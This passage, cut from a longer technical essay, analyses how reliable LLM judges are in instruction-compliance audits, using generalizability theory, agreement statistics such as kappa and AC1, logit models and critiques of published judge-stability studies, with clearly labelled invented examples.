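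Zhu and colleagues compared rotation with other ways of spending the same number of judge calls. In the formulas below, A, J and E are the answer, judge and residual variances, n is the number of scenarios, K is the number of judges and B is the number of calls per scenario. The formulas omit variance from the choice of scenarios, which is the same for every method. The last two columns are for MT-Bench with five calls per question. "Wrong top model" is how often the method ranked a different model first than the full panel did, over 5,000 random samples of the data.

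| Method | Variance of the average | Standard error, Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | J + (A + E)/(nB) | 0.712 | 0.513 |
| A random judge scores each answer | (A + J + E)/(nB) | 0.068 | 0.328 |
| All judges score each answer | (KA + E)/(nB) | 0.076 | 0.272 |
| Judges take turns | (A + E)/(nB) | 0.058 | 0.200 |

When all five judges score each answer, five calls cover only one answer per question, so the answer variance counts five times as much as it would if each call scored a different answer. Random assignment covers five answers, but some judges get more of them than others by chance, so differences in strictness still affect the average somewhat. Rotation also covers five answers and gives every judge an equal share.

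Most of the reduction in standard error comes from using more than one judge. Rotating judges reduces it further than assigning them at random, but for Llama the choice of questions alone adds a standard error of about 0.105 points. With that included, total variance is only about 8% lower with rotation than with random assignment. Rotation is still worth doing because it requires nothing extra.

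The flip rates exaggerate the problem, because the panel's top two models on MT-Bench were only 0.03 points apart. But a single judge's flip rate stayed near 0.5 even when the budget rose to 50 calls per question, while the rate for rotation fell to 0.002. The rotation figure is optimistic, because both the samples and the panel's ranking come from the same data. On MindEval, a single judge chose the wrong top model 20% of the time, and the other three methods never did.

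### What rotation leaves behind

Rotation cancels only each judge's average strictness. If a judge is lenient about short summaries and strict about long ones, part of that effect remains and shrinks only as the number of summaries grows. Any bias that all the judges share also remains, because it is part of the panel's average.

The order of the outputs also affects which judge scores them. If every fourth summary came from the sales department, the same judge would score all the sales summaries. Shuffling the summaries before assigning the judges prevents this. When comparing two versions of an application, the auditor should give both versions' summaries of the same notes to the same judge.

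In the invented tone data, scoring 50 summaries with one judge estimates that judge's average with a standard error of 0.114. Rotating four judges through the same 50 summaries gives essentially the same standard error, but it estimates the four-judge panel's average, which is more useful and takes the same 50 calls. Assigning judges at random would raise the standard error to about 0.120.

These figures treat the panel as fixed. If the result should also hold for other judges, differences in the judges' strictness remain part of the error, and the standard error is the 0.195 calculated earlier. *Hidden Measurement Error* also keeps a term for strictness when it averages over its three judges, even though it treats them as fixed. The wider interval is safer if the next auditor may choose a different panel.

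Rotation is a poor way to find the worst individual summaries, as the split design showed earlier. It is also no longer clearly the best use of a budget when judges' prices differ widely. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* addresses that case.

### Why more questions cannot settle a disagreement between judges

Rotating judges helps when the auditor wants an average over many outputs. When the auditor wants to rank whole systems and every judge scores every system, a judge's general strictness doesn't affect the ranking because it shifts all the scores equally. The choice of judge then matters only if judges disagree about which systems are better.

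Suppose one judge likes an application's informal style and gives it 0.3 points more than other judges would, relative to the other applications it scores (another invented figure). The preference affects every summary, so it doesn't average out. With 1,000 summaries, the application's average is still 0.3 points too high. The error variance for comparing systems, with s for system and i for question, is

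σ²(δ) = σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

Every term except σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ shrinks as the number of questions grows, so by the same algebra as before, a single judge has a ceiling.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* measured that ceiling with about 350,000 judgments. The systems were mostly 42 combinations of a model and a prompt, and nine judges scored their answers from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks and from a set selected for the paper because systems answered its questions differently. The table gives the ceilings for all nine judges and for the six that are current models, and the number of judges needed to reach an Eρ² of 0.80 with 30 questions and three runs.

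| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Selected set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The three extra judges, which include the weak and outdated models, change the results a lot. With only the six current judges, a single judge can reach 0.80 on every set except MT-Bench. The MT-Bench result is close, since the 95% interval for the ceiling, 0.68 to 0.87, includes 0.80.

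Zhu and colleagues published MT-Bench averages that allow a rough check with different judges. The single-judge ceiling is about 0.57 with all five judges and about 0.77 without Qwen. These estimates are imprecise because they cover only five systems, but including one weak judge again makes the whole pool look much less reliable. An auditor who would never use a judge like Qwen should therefore leave it out of the pilot.

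Newer or larger models are not always more accurate judges, so release date and size are not enough to choose the pool. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared judges' verdicts with reference labels on four data sets and found that no judge was best on all of them. Replacing Qwen3 1.7B with the 4B version raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. But on PandaLM, a broader set, the 32B version was no more accurate than the 1.7B version, and none of the upgrades from one MiniMax release to the next made a reliable difference.

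Judges from the same model family may also agree too readily. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after the paper adjusted for how much of the scale each judge used. A panel from one family could therefore look more reliable than a mixed one only because its members have similar preferences.

Averaging over judges reduces their disagreement as the theory predicts. In the paper, judges were grouped into teams of two or three, and each team's scores were averaged. The variance due to the teams' disagreement about the systems was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted value. An auditor can therefore use the required number of judges as the size of the panel to average.

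More questions help at first, so the auditor has to balance the number of questions against the number of judges. For MT-Bench, the best design for 120 calls per system used 30 questions and four judges, and the best design for 1,080 calls used 108 questions and ten judges. Both needed only one run per judge.

### Changing the rubric

Changing how the judges score can help as much as adding judges. For the results above, *Ask Which, Not How Good* used a general 0-to-5 quality rubric on every set of questions. It also scored MT-Bench questions with the benchmark's own rubric, which has a different prompt, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for the math, reasoning and coding questions.

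On the same systems and questions, with eight judges, the share of the variance that came from differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for an Eρ² of 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. (The 0.798 matches the ceiling for six current judges under the general rubric only by chance.)

The experiment changed the prompt, the scale and the reference answers at once, so it can't show which of them helped. The reference answers plausibly did, because a judge that can see the right answer to a math problem relies less on its own opinion. An auditor could try something similar for tone by adding examples of constructive and unconstructive summaries to the prompt, then running the pilot with and without them to see whether σ²ₒⱼ falls. However, the coefficient will also improve if the judges all come to agree on a bad rubric.

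### Comparing two answers

A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, four judges compared answers from 12 systems with answers from GPT-4o mini on 24 questions, twice in each order. After the paper dropped incomplete data and averaged over the two orders, the single-judge ceiling was 0.986. The sample was small, with 11 systems left in the analysis, but even the lower end of the 95% interval, 0.934, is above the MT-Bench ceilings for both rubrics.

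One likely reason is that judges use rating scales differently. A judge that gives everything between 7 and 9 and a judge that uses the full range will report different gaps between two systems, even if both score the same one higher. This difference disappears when the judges only pick a winner.

The drawback is position bias, the effect of the order in which the judge sees the answers. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. A system that should win half the time would win about 54% of the time in first position and 46% in second. The median of 53 published win-rate improvements collected in the paper was 7.0 points, so the order of the answers could create or hide a typical improvement. The advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, so subtracting 8.6 from every system's score wouldn't remove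 the bias.

Some judges favour the second answer. In a pilot comparison of political responses in *Hidden Measurement Error*, the judges picked the second answer about 81% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 picked it 92% of the time. Stronger judges seem less sensitive to order but are still affected. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the answers changed 32% of the verdicts from Qwen3 1.7B and 12% to 15% of those from the MiniMax models. Some of those changes may be due to variation between runs. An auditor should make every comparison in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of calls.

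Pairwise comparison also doesn't guarantee that judges will agree about individual outputs. When *Hidden Measurement Error* switched from ratings to comparisons for the political responses, the share of the variance related to judges rose from 14.5% to 49.7%. The ceiling of 0.986 comes from a different study and concerns agreement about which systems win most often over all the questions. Judges can agree about that even when they disagree about many individual comparisons. Overall agreement is therefore enough for an auditor who ranks systems, but not for one who checks individual summaries.

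### From benchmark rankings to instruction audits

The result about system × judge disagreement also applies directly when an auditor compares this month's version of an application with last month's. To check for such disagreement, the auditor can calculate the difference between the versions separately for each judge.

Suppose the new version's tone score changes by 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 and −0.10 points under four judges (also invented). The average improvement is 0.125 points. The spread between judges gives a standard error of 0.09, and with only four judges the 95% interval is 0.125 ± 0.29. The auditor can't claim an improvement for judges in general, even with thousands of summaries. An auditor who had used only the first judge would have reported an improvement of 0.30.

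The ceiling values don't apply to other sets of systems because they depend on how much the systems differ. The benchmark's systems ranged from 2024 models to current frontier models. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* included only ten current frontier models, the share of variance due to systems on MT-Bench fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. Two monthly versions of one application probably differ even less, so they would be harder to rank reliably than the benchmark's systems.

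The benchmark judges also rate overall quality, safety or clinical skill, whereas judges in an instruction audit decide whether an output followed one particular rule. Judges might agree almost perfectly about whether a required phrase is present and disagree widely about whether the tone is constructive. The selected question set in *Ask Which, Not How Good* included rules about format and length, but the judges gave each answer a single score for overall quality, so the ceiling of 0.929 doesn't show how well judges check a word limit.

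A more basic limitation of pairwise comparison in an audit is that it can show which version follows an instruction better, but not whether either version follows it. If the limit is 200 words and two summaries have 240 and 260, a judge may correctly pick the shorter one even though both break the limit. The auditor still needs a separate check for whether each version follows the instruction.

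## Pass or fail verdicts when almost everything passes

A check on whether a summary follows an instruction usually ends in pass or fail, and if the application works well, nearly every summary passes. Generalizability theory still applies if the auditor scores a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, but the coefficient can be very low even for a judge that rarely changes its verdict.

### An accurate judge with a coefficient of 0.49

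Take an invented judge that checks the word limit and makes a mistake on 1% of runs. It fails a compliant summary 1% of the time and passes an overlong one 1% of the time, independently on each run. Two runs agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

0.99² + 0.01² = 0.980

That figure is the same for any batch of summaries, but the coefficient depends on the share P that comply. A compliant summary has a universe score of 0.99 and an overlong one has 0.01, a difference of 0.98, so the universe-score variance is 0.98² × P(1 − P). The run variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for both kinds.

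| Summaries that truly pass (invented) | Universe-score variance | Run variance | Eρ², one run | Runs needed for 0.80 | Chance that a second run repeats a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2401 | 0.0099 | 0.96 | 1 | 98% |
| 99% | 0.0095 | 0.0099 | 0.49 | 5 | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.0099 | 0 | impossible | 1% |

Suppose a judge that is right 99% of the time checks 1,000 summaries, ten of which are too long. On average, one run fails 9.9 of those ten and 9.9 of the 990 compliant ones, so half of the fail verdicts are wrong. The verdicts are still stable overall, with two runs agreeing on 98% of the summaries, because most summaries are compliant and pass both times. If every summary complies, there are no real differences for the judge to detect, and every fail verdict is wrong.

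The five runs in the table assume that the auditor averages the verdicts to get the score. With three runs, a majority vote has a coefficient of 0.97, compared with 0.74 for the average, and is wrong 0.03% of the time. Voting does better because it discards a single stray fail, which would lower the average to 0.67. This advantage depends on the invented judge spreading its mistakes evenly over the summaries. Voting helps less when the mistakes fall mostly on close cases, as in Ayyagari's data.

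### The kappa paradox

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in 1990 as high agreement but low kappa, and others call it the kappa paradox. Shergadwala reports a clear case in which LLM judges checked whether the headline of an AI-written career statement started with an active verb. The judges' agreement was 99.80% and Gwet's AC1, another agreement statistic, was 0.996, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.523.

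The percentage is the simplest of the three. It is the share of repeated runs that gave the same answer. Kappa and AC1 both start from the share of *pairs* of runs that agree, then correct it for chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa and AC1 differ in how they calculate chance agreement. For kappa, it is the probability that two randomly chosen verdicts match, which is μ² + (1 − μ)², where μ is the share of all verdicts that are passes. If 98% of verdicts are passes, chance agreement is about 0.96. That leaves only 0.04 for agreement beyond chance, so even a little disagreement lowers kappa a lot. AC1 assumes that raters agree by chance only when they are uncertain, and with two categories it puts chance agreement at 2μ(1 − μ). This is 0.5 when the verdicts split evenly and nearly zero when almost all of them are passes.

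| Summaries that truly pass (invented) | Agreement between two runs | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

The kappa column repeats the Eρ² column of the earlier table, and this is no accident. With scores of 0 and 1, the probability that two runs disagree is twice the run variance. One minus kappa's chance agreement is 2μ(1 − μ), which is twice the total variance. So, apart from small-sample corrections,

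kappa = 1 − run variance / total variance = Eρ² for one run

An auditor who dismisses a low kappa as a quirk of the statistic would have to dismiss the generalizability coefficient too.

Shergadwala dismisses it, calling low kappas in this setting "statistical artifacts of skewed distributions" and not evidence of real disagreement. This is partly right, because a kappa of 0.523 doesn't mean the judges often changed their verdicts, and anyone who reads it as "moderate agreement" without looking at the pass rate will be misled. But it also indicates that the data contained very few failures and that the judges' rare fail verdicts were hard to reproduce.

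The paper doesn't give a pass rate for the headline check, but one can be estimated from kappa and AC1. If both had come from a single table of verdicts, about 0.4% of the verdicts would have been fails, equivalent to about half of one of the 120 career statements. Another check in the same study, on whether the statement quoted one of the worker's career goals, had lower agreement (97.61%) but a higher kappa (0.727). The same calculation puts its rarer verdict at about 10%, so those judges had far more failures to tell apart from passes.

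Part of the headline figure looks like a different kind of artifact, caused by how Shergadwala averaged kappa. Kappa fell from 0.874 with five runs to 0.523 with all 90, while agreement stayed between 99.7% and 99.9%. The reliability of one run shouldn't depend on how often the researcher repeats it. Shergadwala calculated kappa separately for each of 16 pairings of a judge with a model that wrote the statements, then averaged the results. If every verdict in a pairing was the same, kappa was undefined and Shergadwala entered 1.0. More runs gave each pairing more chances to produce a stray fail, and just one takes kappa from 1.0 to about zero. The 0.523 is probably an average of perfect scores and some very low ones.

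Entering 1.0 is also generous, because a judge that passes everything on every run may be excellent or may be unable to fail anything. AC1 has the same weakness, since it is 0.98 for the invented judge even when the batch contains no failures. It is a reasonable measure of how steady the verdicts are, but an auditor shouldn't cite it as evidence that the judge can find a bad summary.

### Linear and logit models

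The calculations so far use a linear model, which adds up effects on the scale from 0 to 1. When nearly everything passes, this model can predict a pass probability above 1. It also assumes the same run noise for every output, but a summary that passes half the time has a run variance of 0.25, while one that passes 99% of the time has a run variance of 0.0099. The April 2026 version of *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* describes the linear model as adequate for pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 and recommends a check with a logit model at the extremes.

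A logit model adds up effects on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a pass. A one-point rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, more than the 0.41 added by a ten-point rise from 50% to 60%. The log-odds scale has no natural unit for run noise, so statisticians fix the variance of that noise at π²/3, about 3.29, and measure everything else against it.

The two models can therefore give different variance shares for the same verdicts. For the invented judge, compliant and overlong summaries differ by 9.19 in log-odds. If half the summaries comply, differences between summaries make up 87% of the variance on the logit scale and 96% on the linear scale. If 99% comply, those shares fall to 20% and 49%.

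The choice of scale mattered a lot in the AILuminate data, where about 94% of verdicts were "safe". In the April version of *Hidden Measurement Error*, judges' disagreement about particular responses made up 44% of the variance of a verdict on the linear scale and 87% on the logit scale. The paper took the higher figure as confirmation that this disagreement dominated.

The 87% is hard to trust. Run noise, fixed at 3.29, was 1.8% of the total variance, which implies that the disagreement had a standard deviation of about 12.6 in log-odds. A shift of that size would turn a 50% chance of "safe" into 99.9997%. The likely cause is unanimous verdicts. Each judge marked each response 120 times, and if all 120 verdicts are "safe", the best-fitting log-odds are infinite. The data then show that the effect is large but barely constrain its size.

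The version of May 2026 doesn't keep this comparison. It repeats the check for the variance of the *average* safe rate:

| Share of the variance of the average | Linear | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge strictness | 43.8% | 70.7% |
| Response × judge | 16.7% | 4.3% |

Switching to the logit scale now shrinks the share of variance due to disagreement about particular responses, whereas before it doubled that share. Strictness is still the largest source of variance in the average on both scales, but how much it contributes depends heavily on the model. The simulations in the April version don't help much in choosing between the models, because they didn't cover pass rates above 0.9, and the safety data have a pass rate of 0.94.

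An auditor who reports pass rates will probably find the linear model more useful, since its standard errors are in percentage points and the D-study formulas apply directly. The logit model is still worth fitting to check which source of variance is largest. If the two models differ on this, the auditor should look at the verdicts themselves, starting with how many summaries ever fail.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also applied models of this kind to AI benchmarks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes the logit model with random effects. According to *Hidden Measurement Error*, it distinguishes a system's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions, and separates variance between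 questions from variance within them. It doesn't offer D-study projections, so an auditor would still have to work out the number of runs separately.

### Reporting a pass rate

Many audits only need to say what share of summaries passed. The coefficient is then the wrong figure to worry about, and the auditor should report a standard error. For one run of one judge on N summaries, it is

√(μ(1 − μ)/N)

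With 1,000 summaries and the invented judge, the standard error of the pass rate is 1.6 percentage points when half the summaries comply and 0.44 points when 99% do. The pass rate is therefore most precise when nearly all summaries comply, even though the coefficient looks poor in that case. A claim about judges in general also needs the strictness term.

The estimate can still be slightly off. If 99% of summaries comply, the invented judge reports a pass rate of 98.0% on average, because it has far more compliant summaries to wrongly fail than overlong ones to wrongly pass. Judging more summaries doesn't correct this, but taking the majority verdict of three runs raises the average to 98.97%.

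When nothing fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd. The auditor can instead calculate the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If none of 50 summaries fail, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 5.8%, so the batch can't support a claim of 99% compliance. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 summaries without a failure. Running the same 50 summaries six times each is not a substitute for 300 different ones. The limit also assumes that the judge would have caught any failure.

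### Reliability at a cut-off

If the auditor has graded scores and a pass mark, there is a coefficient designed for the purpose. Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed it in 1977 for mastery tests, in which students pass if they score above a set mark. With λ for the pass mark and μ for the average score, the index is

Φ(λ) = [σ²ₒ + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²ₒ + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

The index for pass or fail verdicts is the dependability coefficient with the squared distance between the average score and the pass mark added to the signal. If most summaries score well above the mark, an error of half a point rarely moves a summary across it, so the index is high even when the summaries hardly differ.

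In the invented tone data, σ²ₒ is 0.40 and the absolute error of a single call is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35. Suppose the average is 3.9 and the auditor flags everything below 3. Then

Φ(3) = (0.40 + 0.81) / (0.40 + 0.81 + 0.35) = 0.78

whereas the ordinary Φ is 0.53. Two judges with one run each raise Φ(3) to 0.87, so the auditor would need two judges to reach 0.80 instead of the four that Φ required. (In a small pilot, the squared distance comes out a little too large, because the observed average is itself uncertain. The usual correction subtracts the error variance of that average.)

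Φ(λ) depends on the pass mark. If the client lowered the mark to 2, Φ(λ) for a single call would rise to 0.92 with the same judge and summaries. Φ(λ) is also an average over the whole batch, so a high value doesn't make a summary that deserves a 3.1 any less likely to be misjudged.

Pass-or-fail verdicts have a natural cut-off at 0.5, where half the runs pass. For the invented word-limit judge, every summary's universe score is 0.49 above or below that cut-off. The numerator of Φ(0.5) is therefore always 0.49² = 0.2401, and Φ(0.5) is 0.96 whether half, 99% or all of the summaries comply. This makes Φ(0.5) a good measure of whether another run would put a summary on the same side of the cut-off, but like AC1, it can be high in a batch that contains no failures.

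### Adding known failures to the pilot

If 99% of summaries comply, a random pilot of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no failures. In that case, the auditor can estimate how often the judge fails compliant summaries, but not how often it passes noncompliant ones. The auditor can fix this by seeding the pilot with summaries known to be failures.

A judge worse than the invented one might also fail 1% of compliant summaries but pass 20% of the overlong ones. On ordinary summaries, two runs of the worse judge would agree 97.7% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the better one, a difference too small for any pilot of reasonable size to detect. If 50 overlong summaries were added, the worse judge would miss about ten of them on each run, and the better judge would miss one or none.

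Seeding also changes what the coefficient describes. In a pilot where half the summaries are seeded failures, the better judge has an Eρ² of 0.96, but in ordinary use it is still 0.49. An auditor who reports the 0.96 without mentioning the seeds is describing an application that breaks the word limit half the time. The solution is to estimate the two error rates separately and put them back together at the ordinary pass rate. If the judge fails compliant summaries with probability a and passes failing ones with probability b, then

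universe-score variance = (1 − a − b)² × P(1 − P)

run variance = P × a(1 − a) + (1 − P) × b(1 − b)

For the worse judge, the seeded pilot gives an Eρ² of 0.65. At a pass rate of 99%, the formulas give 0.35, and the auditor would need to average eight runs instead of five. The formulas assume that all failures are equally hard to catch, which is wrong if the judge misses the same ten summaries on every run.

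The seeds therefore have to resemble the failures the application would really produce. A 400-word summary is too easy a test if actual violations run to 205 or 210 words. Code can find real violations of the word limit in a few thousand old summaries, but people have to find the tone failures. If they read only summaries that another judge has flagged, they will leave out the failures that judges tend to miss.

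## How stability differs between instruction types

The most detailed evidence on how stability differs between instruction types comes from Shergadwala's *The Stability Trap*, in which LLM judges repeated the same checks 90 times on each output. Their verdicts almost never changed for any type of instruction, but their justifications kept changing for some types.

### Objective, subjective and conditional instructions

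Shergadwala classifies instructions by whether they are objective or subjective, and by whether they always apply or apply only under some condition. Anyone could verify an objective instruction as followed or not, either by checking the response's form (a word limit, or valid JSON, a standard format for structured data) or by reading the text for its facts. Judging whether a response follows a subjective instruction, such as to use a motivational tone, depends on interpretation.

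The study left out conditional instructions, such as one application's rule to add a sentence about future challenges if the employee was ready for promotion. When that sentence is missing, a judge given only the output can't tell whether the employee wasn't ready or the application failed to follow the rule. The judges in this study could probably have checked, because they also received the application's filled-in prompt, which stated whether the employee was ready. An auditor who has the inputs can use code to select the outputs where the condition holds, and then treat the instruction like any other.

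The objective and subjective types also overlap, as Shergadwala acknowledges. The study counts "avoids absolute terms" as subjective, although a program could easily search for "always" and "never".

### Two applications and 115,200 judgments

The study simulated two human-resources applications. One turned notes about an employee into a performance review, and the other turned a worker's history and goals into a "career vision statement". Gemini 3 Pro generated 50 fictional employees for the first and 30 fictional workers for the second. Four models each generated an output for every person, for a total of 320.

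The same four models then judged all the outputs, including their own. They were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and an auditor would probably not choose any of them now.

Gemini 3 Pro also drafted yes-or-no questions from each application's instructions, and human experts checked them. Each application had eight objective and seven subjective questions. For each question, the judge wrote a short justification, then answered yes or no. All judges ran at temperature zero, in groups of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 runs. Each judge therefore ran 90 times per output, for a total of 320 outputs × 90 runs × 4 judges = 115,200 judgments, each covering a list of questions.

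### Verdicts that hardly change

| Application | Instruction type | Average agreement between runs | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance review | Objective | 99.88% | 0.32 |
| Performance review | Subjective | 99.98% | 0.03 |
| Career statement | Objective | 99.30% | 1.42 |
| Career statement | Subjective | 99.99% | 0.03 |

The score in the last column is the share of questions that an output passed on one run. Shergadwala defines it as a fraction between 0 and 1 but doesn't give a unit for its standard deviation. The unit must be percentage points, because the standard deviation of such a fraction can't be 1.42. So the objective score of a typical career statement varied by about 1.4 percentage points from run to run. That is small, but it is nearly 50 times as much as the subjective score varied.

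A few questions caused most of the difference in agreement between subjective and objective instructions, so it may not mean that judges are steadier on subjective ones. In the career statements, three of the eight objective questions produced 86% of the dissenting verdicts. They asked whether the statement quoted a career goal exactly, whether its last sentence was in the future tense, and whether it contained both the worker's job title and one of the jobs they were interested in. Agreement on the 500-word limit was 99.99%. The 200-word limit for performance reviews had the lowest agreement in its set, at 99.57%, perhaps because more of those outputs were close to the limit.

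Agreement was 100% on 12 of the 14 subjective questions. The applications had instructions to be constructive or motivational, and current models rarely fail at that, so the judges may have answered yes every time. Shergadwala also raises this possibility.

### How the study compared justifications

Shergadwala defines reasoning stability as the share of runs that gave the most common justification. Finding that share takes several steps:

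1. A program extracts the core of each justification. For a word limit this is the number of words the judge reported, for most checks of wording it is the phrase in quotation marks, and for the remaining questions it is the whole sentence without punctuation and common words.
2. A small language model converts each extract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together.
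3. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, groups extracts that are very close. Shergadwala set the distance small enough to keep "155" and "156" apart.
4. The size of the largest group, divided by the number of runs, is the reasoning stability for that output, judge and question. The study then averages over outputs and judges.

| Question | Type | Verdict agreement | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|---|---|
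| Review has at most 200 words | Objective | 99.57% | 19% |
| Statement has at most 500 words | Objective | 99.99% | 30% |
| Growth section opens with the required phrase | Objective | 99.77% | 99% |
| Statement quotes a career goal exactly | Objective | 97.61% | 96% |
| Last sentence is in the future tense | Objective | 98.55% | 74% |
| Review has a constructive tone | Subjective | 100% | 71% |
| Statement feels action-oriented | Subjective | 100% | 35% |
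| Headline works as a slogan | Subjective | 99.95% | 83% |

Reasoning stability was above 90% for all but one of the exact-match checks, while the subjective criteria for the career statement ranged from 35% to 83%. Shergadwala attributes this to an exact match giving the judge one obvious thing to quote. To show that a statement feels action-oriented, a judge might cite "transform" on one run and "lead" on the next.

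Verdicts on an instruction can be unstable even when the justifications for them are stable, and vice versa, so an auditor can't infer the stability of one from the other. The career-goal check had the least stable verdicts in the study but some of the most stable justifications, while the 500-word limit showed the reverse.

The comparison between types is also less fair than the table suggests. The program counts two runs as a perfect match when they quote the same required phrase, but if one run calls a review "supportive and constructive" and another calls it "encouraging in tone", it may count these as different reasons, although most people would say they are the same. Paraphrasing may therefore explain some of the low scores for subjective questions.

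### Why the number of runs changes the result

For the 200-word limit, reasoning stability was 33% with five runs, 22% with 20, and 19% with all 90. It fell because the largest group's share of the runs is usually inflated in a small sample, not because the judges became less stable. With five runs, that share can't be less than 20%, even if every run gives a different number.

Suppose a hypothetical judge is equally likely to give any of ten word counts. Over many runs, the most common count's share would approach 10%. Its expected share is about 36% with five runs and about 15% with 90, so the larger number of runs can by itself explain the decline in the real figures.

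The share rises for other questions, such as whether the performance review was valid JSON, where it went from 69% with five runs to 88% with 90. Extra runs may have linked justifications that had looked separate, because the clustering algorithm can join two texts through a third that lies between them. Whatever the cause, an auditor shouldn't compare reasoning stability between studies with different numbers of runs.

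For word counts, a better measure is the share of pairs of runs that report the same number, because its average doesn't depend on how many runs there are. For the invented judge, it averages 10% with either five runs or 90.

### Treating a word count as a number

Even the share of matching pairs would count 185 and 186 as a mismatch, the same as 185 and 260. If a judge's counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of only two words, its most common count appears in about 20% of runs. A reasoning stability of 19% could therefore come from judges that are nearly right every time, or from judges that repeatedly give a few round numbers that are far apart.

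The auditor can measure a judge's average counting error and how much its counts vary between runs by analysing the extracted counts as numeric scores. In an invented example with a 200-word limit, a judge undercounts by six words on average, and its counts have a standard deviation of four words between runs.

| True length (invented) | Average count | Runs that pass it | Chance that two runs agree on the verdict | Runs with the most common count |
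|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 words | 154 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 197 words | 191 | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| 205 words | 199 | 65% | 54% | 10% |

The justifications are equally unstable in all three rows, but this only affects the verdict when the summary is close to the limit. If most of the outputs in Shergadwala's study were well under the limit, we would expect near-perfect verdicts even with unstable counts.

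A judge's miscount on a 160-word summary makes no difference if the auditor uses only the verdicts. But if the justifications go into the audit file as evidence, recording 185 words for a 192-word text puts a false statement in the file, even though the verdict is correct. Shergadwala is mainly worried about this second case because regulators may rely on such records.

A G-study can also analyze the counts like any other score. Suppose the variance components, in squared words, are 400 for the summaries, 36 for judges, 25 for output × judge and 16 for runs (all invented). The Eρ² of a single call is 400/441 = 0.91, which is high. But the absolute error is √(36 + 25 + 16), or about 8.8 words, so a single reported count of 190 leaves doubt about whether the summary is under 200.

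If the auditor first subtracts the true length from each count, the components describe the judges' mistakes directly. The output component then shows whether all the judges miscount the same summaries, such as those with many hyphenated words. But an auditor who knows the true length doesn't need the judge, so the method is more useful for things that only a reader can count, as when an instruction asks for at least two accomplishments or no more than three recommendations.

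### What a G-study would add

The study's tables average within-judge stability over 16 pairings of a judge with a model that wrote the outputs. Shergadwala averaged this way because pooling the raw verdicts would mix differences between the writing models with the judges' instability. A G-study separates these two sources of variation without averaging them away.

The averages can't show whether the judges agree with one another, and for tone that is the component most likely to matter. In an invented case, three judges say that all 200 performance reviews are constructive, and they say so on every run. The fourth judge fails the same 40 reviews every time. Agreement within each judge is 100%, so Shergadwala's measure would be perfect. The variance components are

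- **output:** 0
- **judge:** 0.010
- **output × judge:** 0.040
- **run:** 0

The generalizability coefficient is zero. No other judge shares the fourth judge's opinion of the 40 reviews, so all of it counts as disagreement. Neither repeating the runs nor grouping the justifications would reveal the problem.

The tables also lack the variance between outputs, which a coefficient needs for its numerator and which would be zero if every output passed.

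The raw data would support a proper G-study, because every judge evaluated every output many times. With a column for the person (`profile`) and one for the model that wrote the output (`generator`), the model for one question would be:

```r
fit <- lmer(verdict ~ 1 + (1 | profile) + (1 | generator) + (1 | judge) +
              (1 | profile:generator) + (1 | profile:judge) +
              (1 | generator:judge) + (1 | profile:generator:judge),
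            data = subset(runs, question == "future_tense"))
```

The `generator:judge` term covers judges that are more lenient towards some models' writing, which could include their own. With only four judges and four generators, the estimates for both would be rough. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the auditor should also compare the result with a logit model. Three runs per judge would have been enough to separate run noise from disagreement, and would have taken 3,840 judgments instead of 115,200. The savings could have gone towards more judges.

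A G-study estimates one run variance for the whole pool, so the auditor should also look at each judge separately. Shergadwala reports that the smallest judge's agreement fell to 88.6% on whether the first sentence contained both the employee's name and the review period. (This is hard to square with the average of 99.70% for that question, since even one of the 16 pairings at 88.6% would have pulled it down to 99.29% or lower.)

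### Newer judges on single instructions

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 653 requirements from 141 instructions. People had labelled each requirement as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. The requirements fall into eight types, including numeric limits, required words, format and style.

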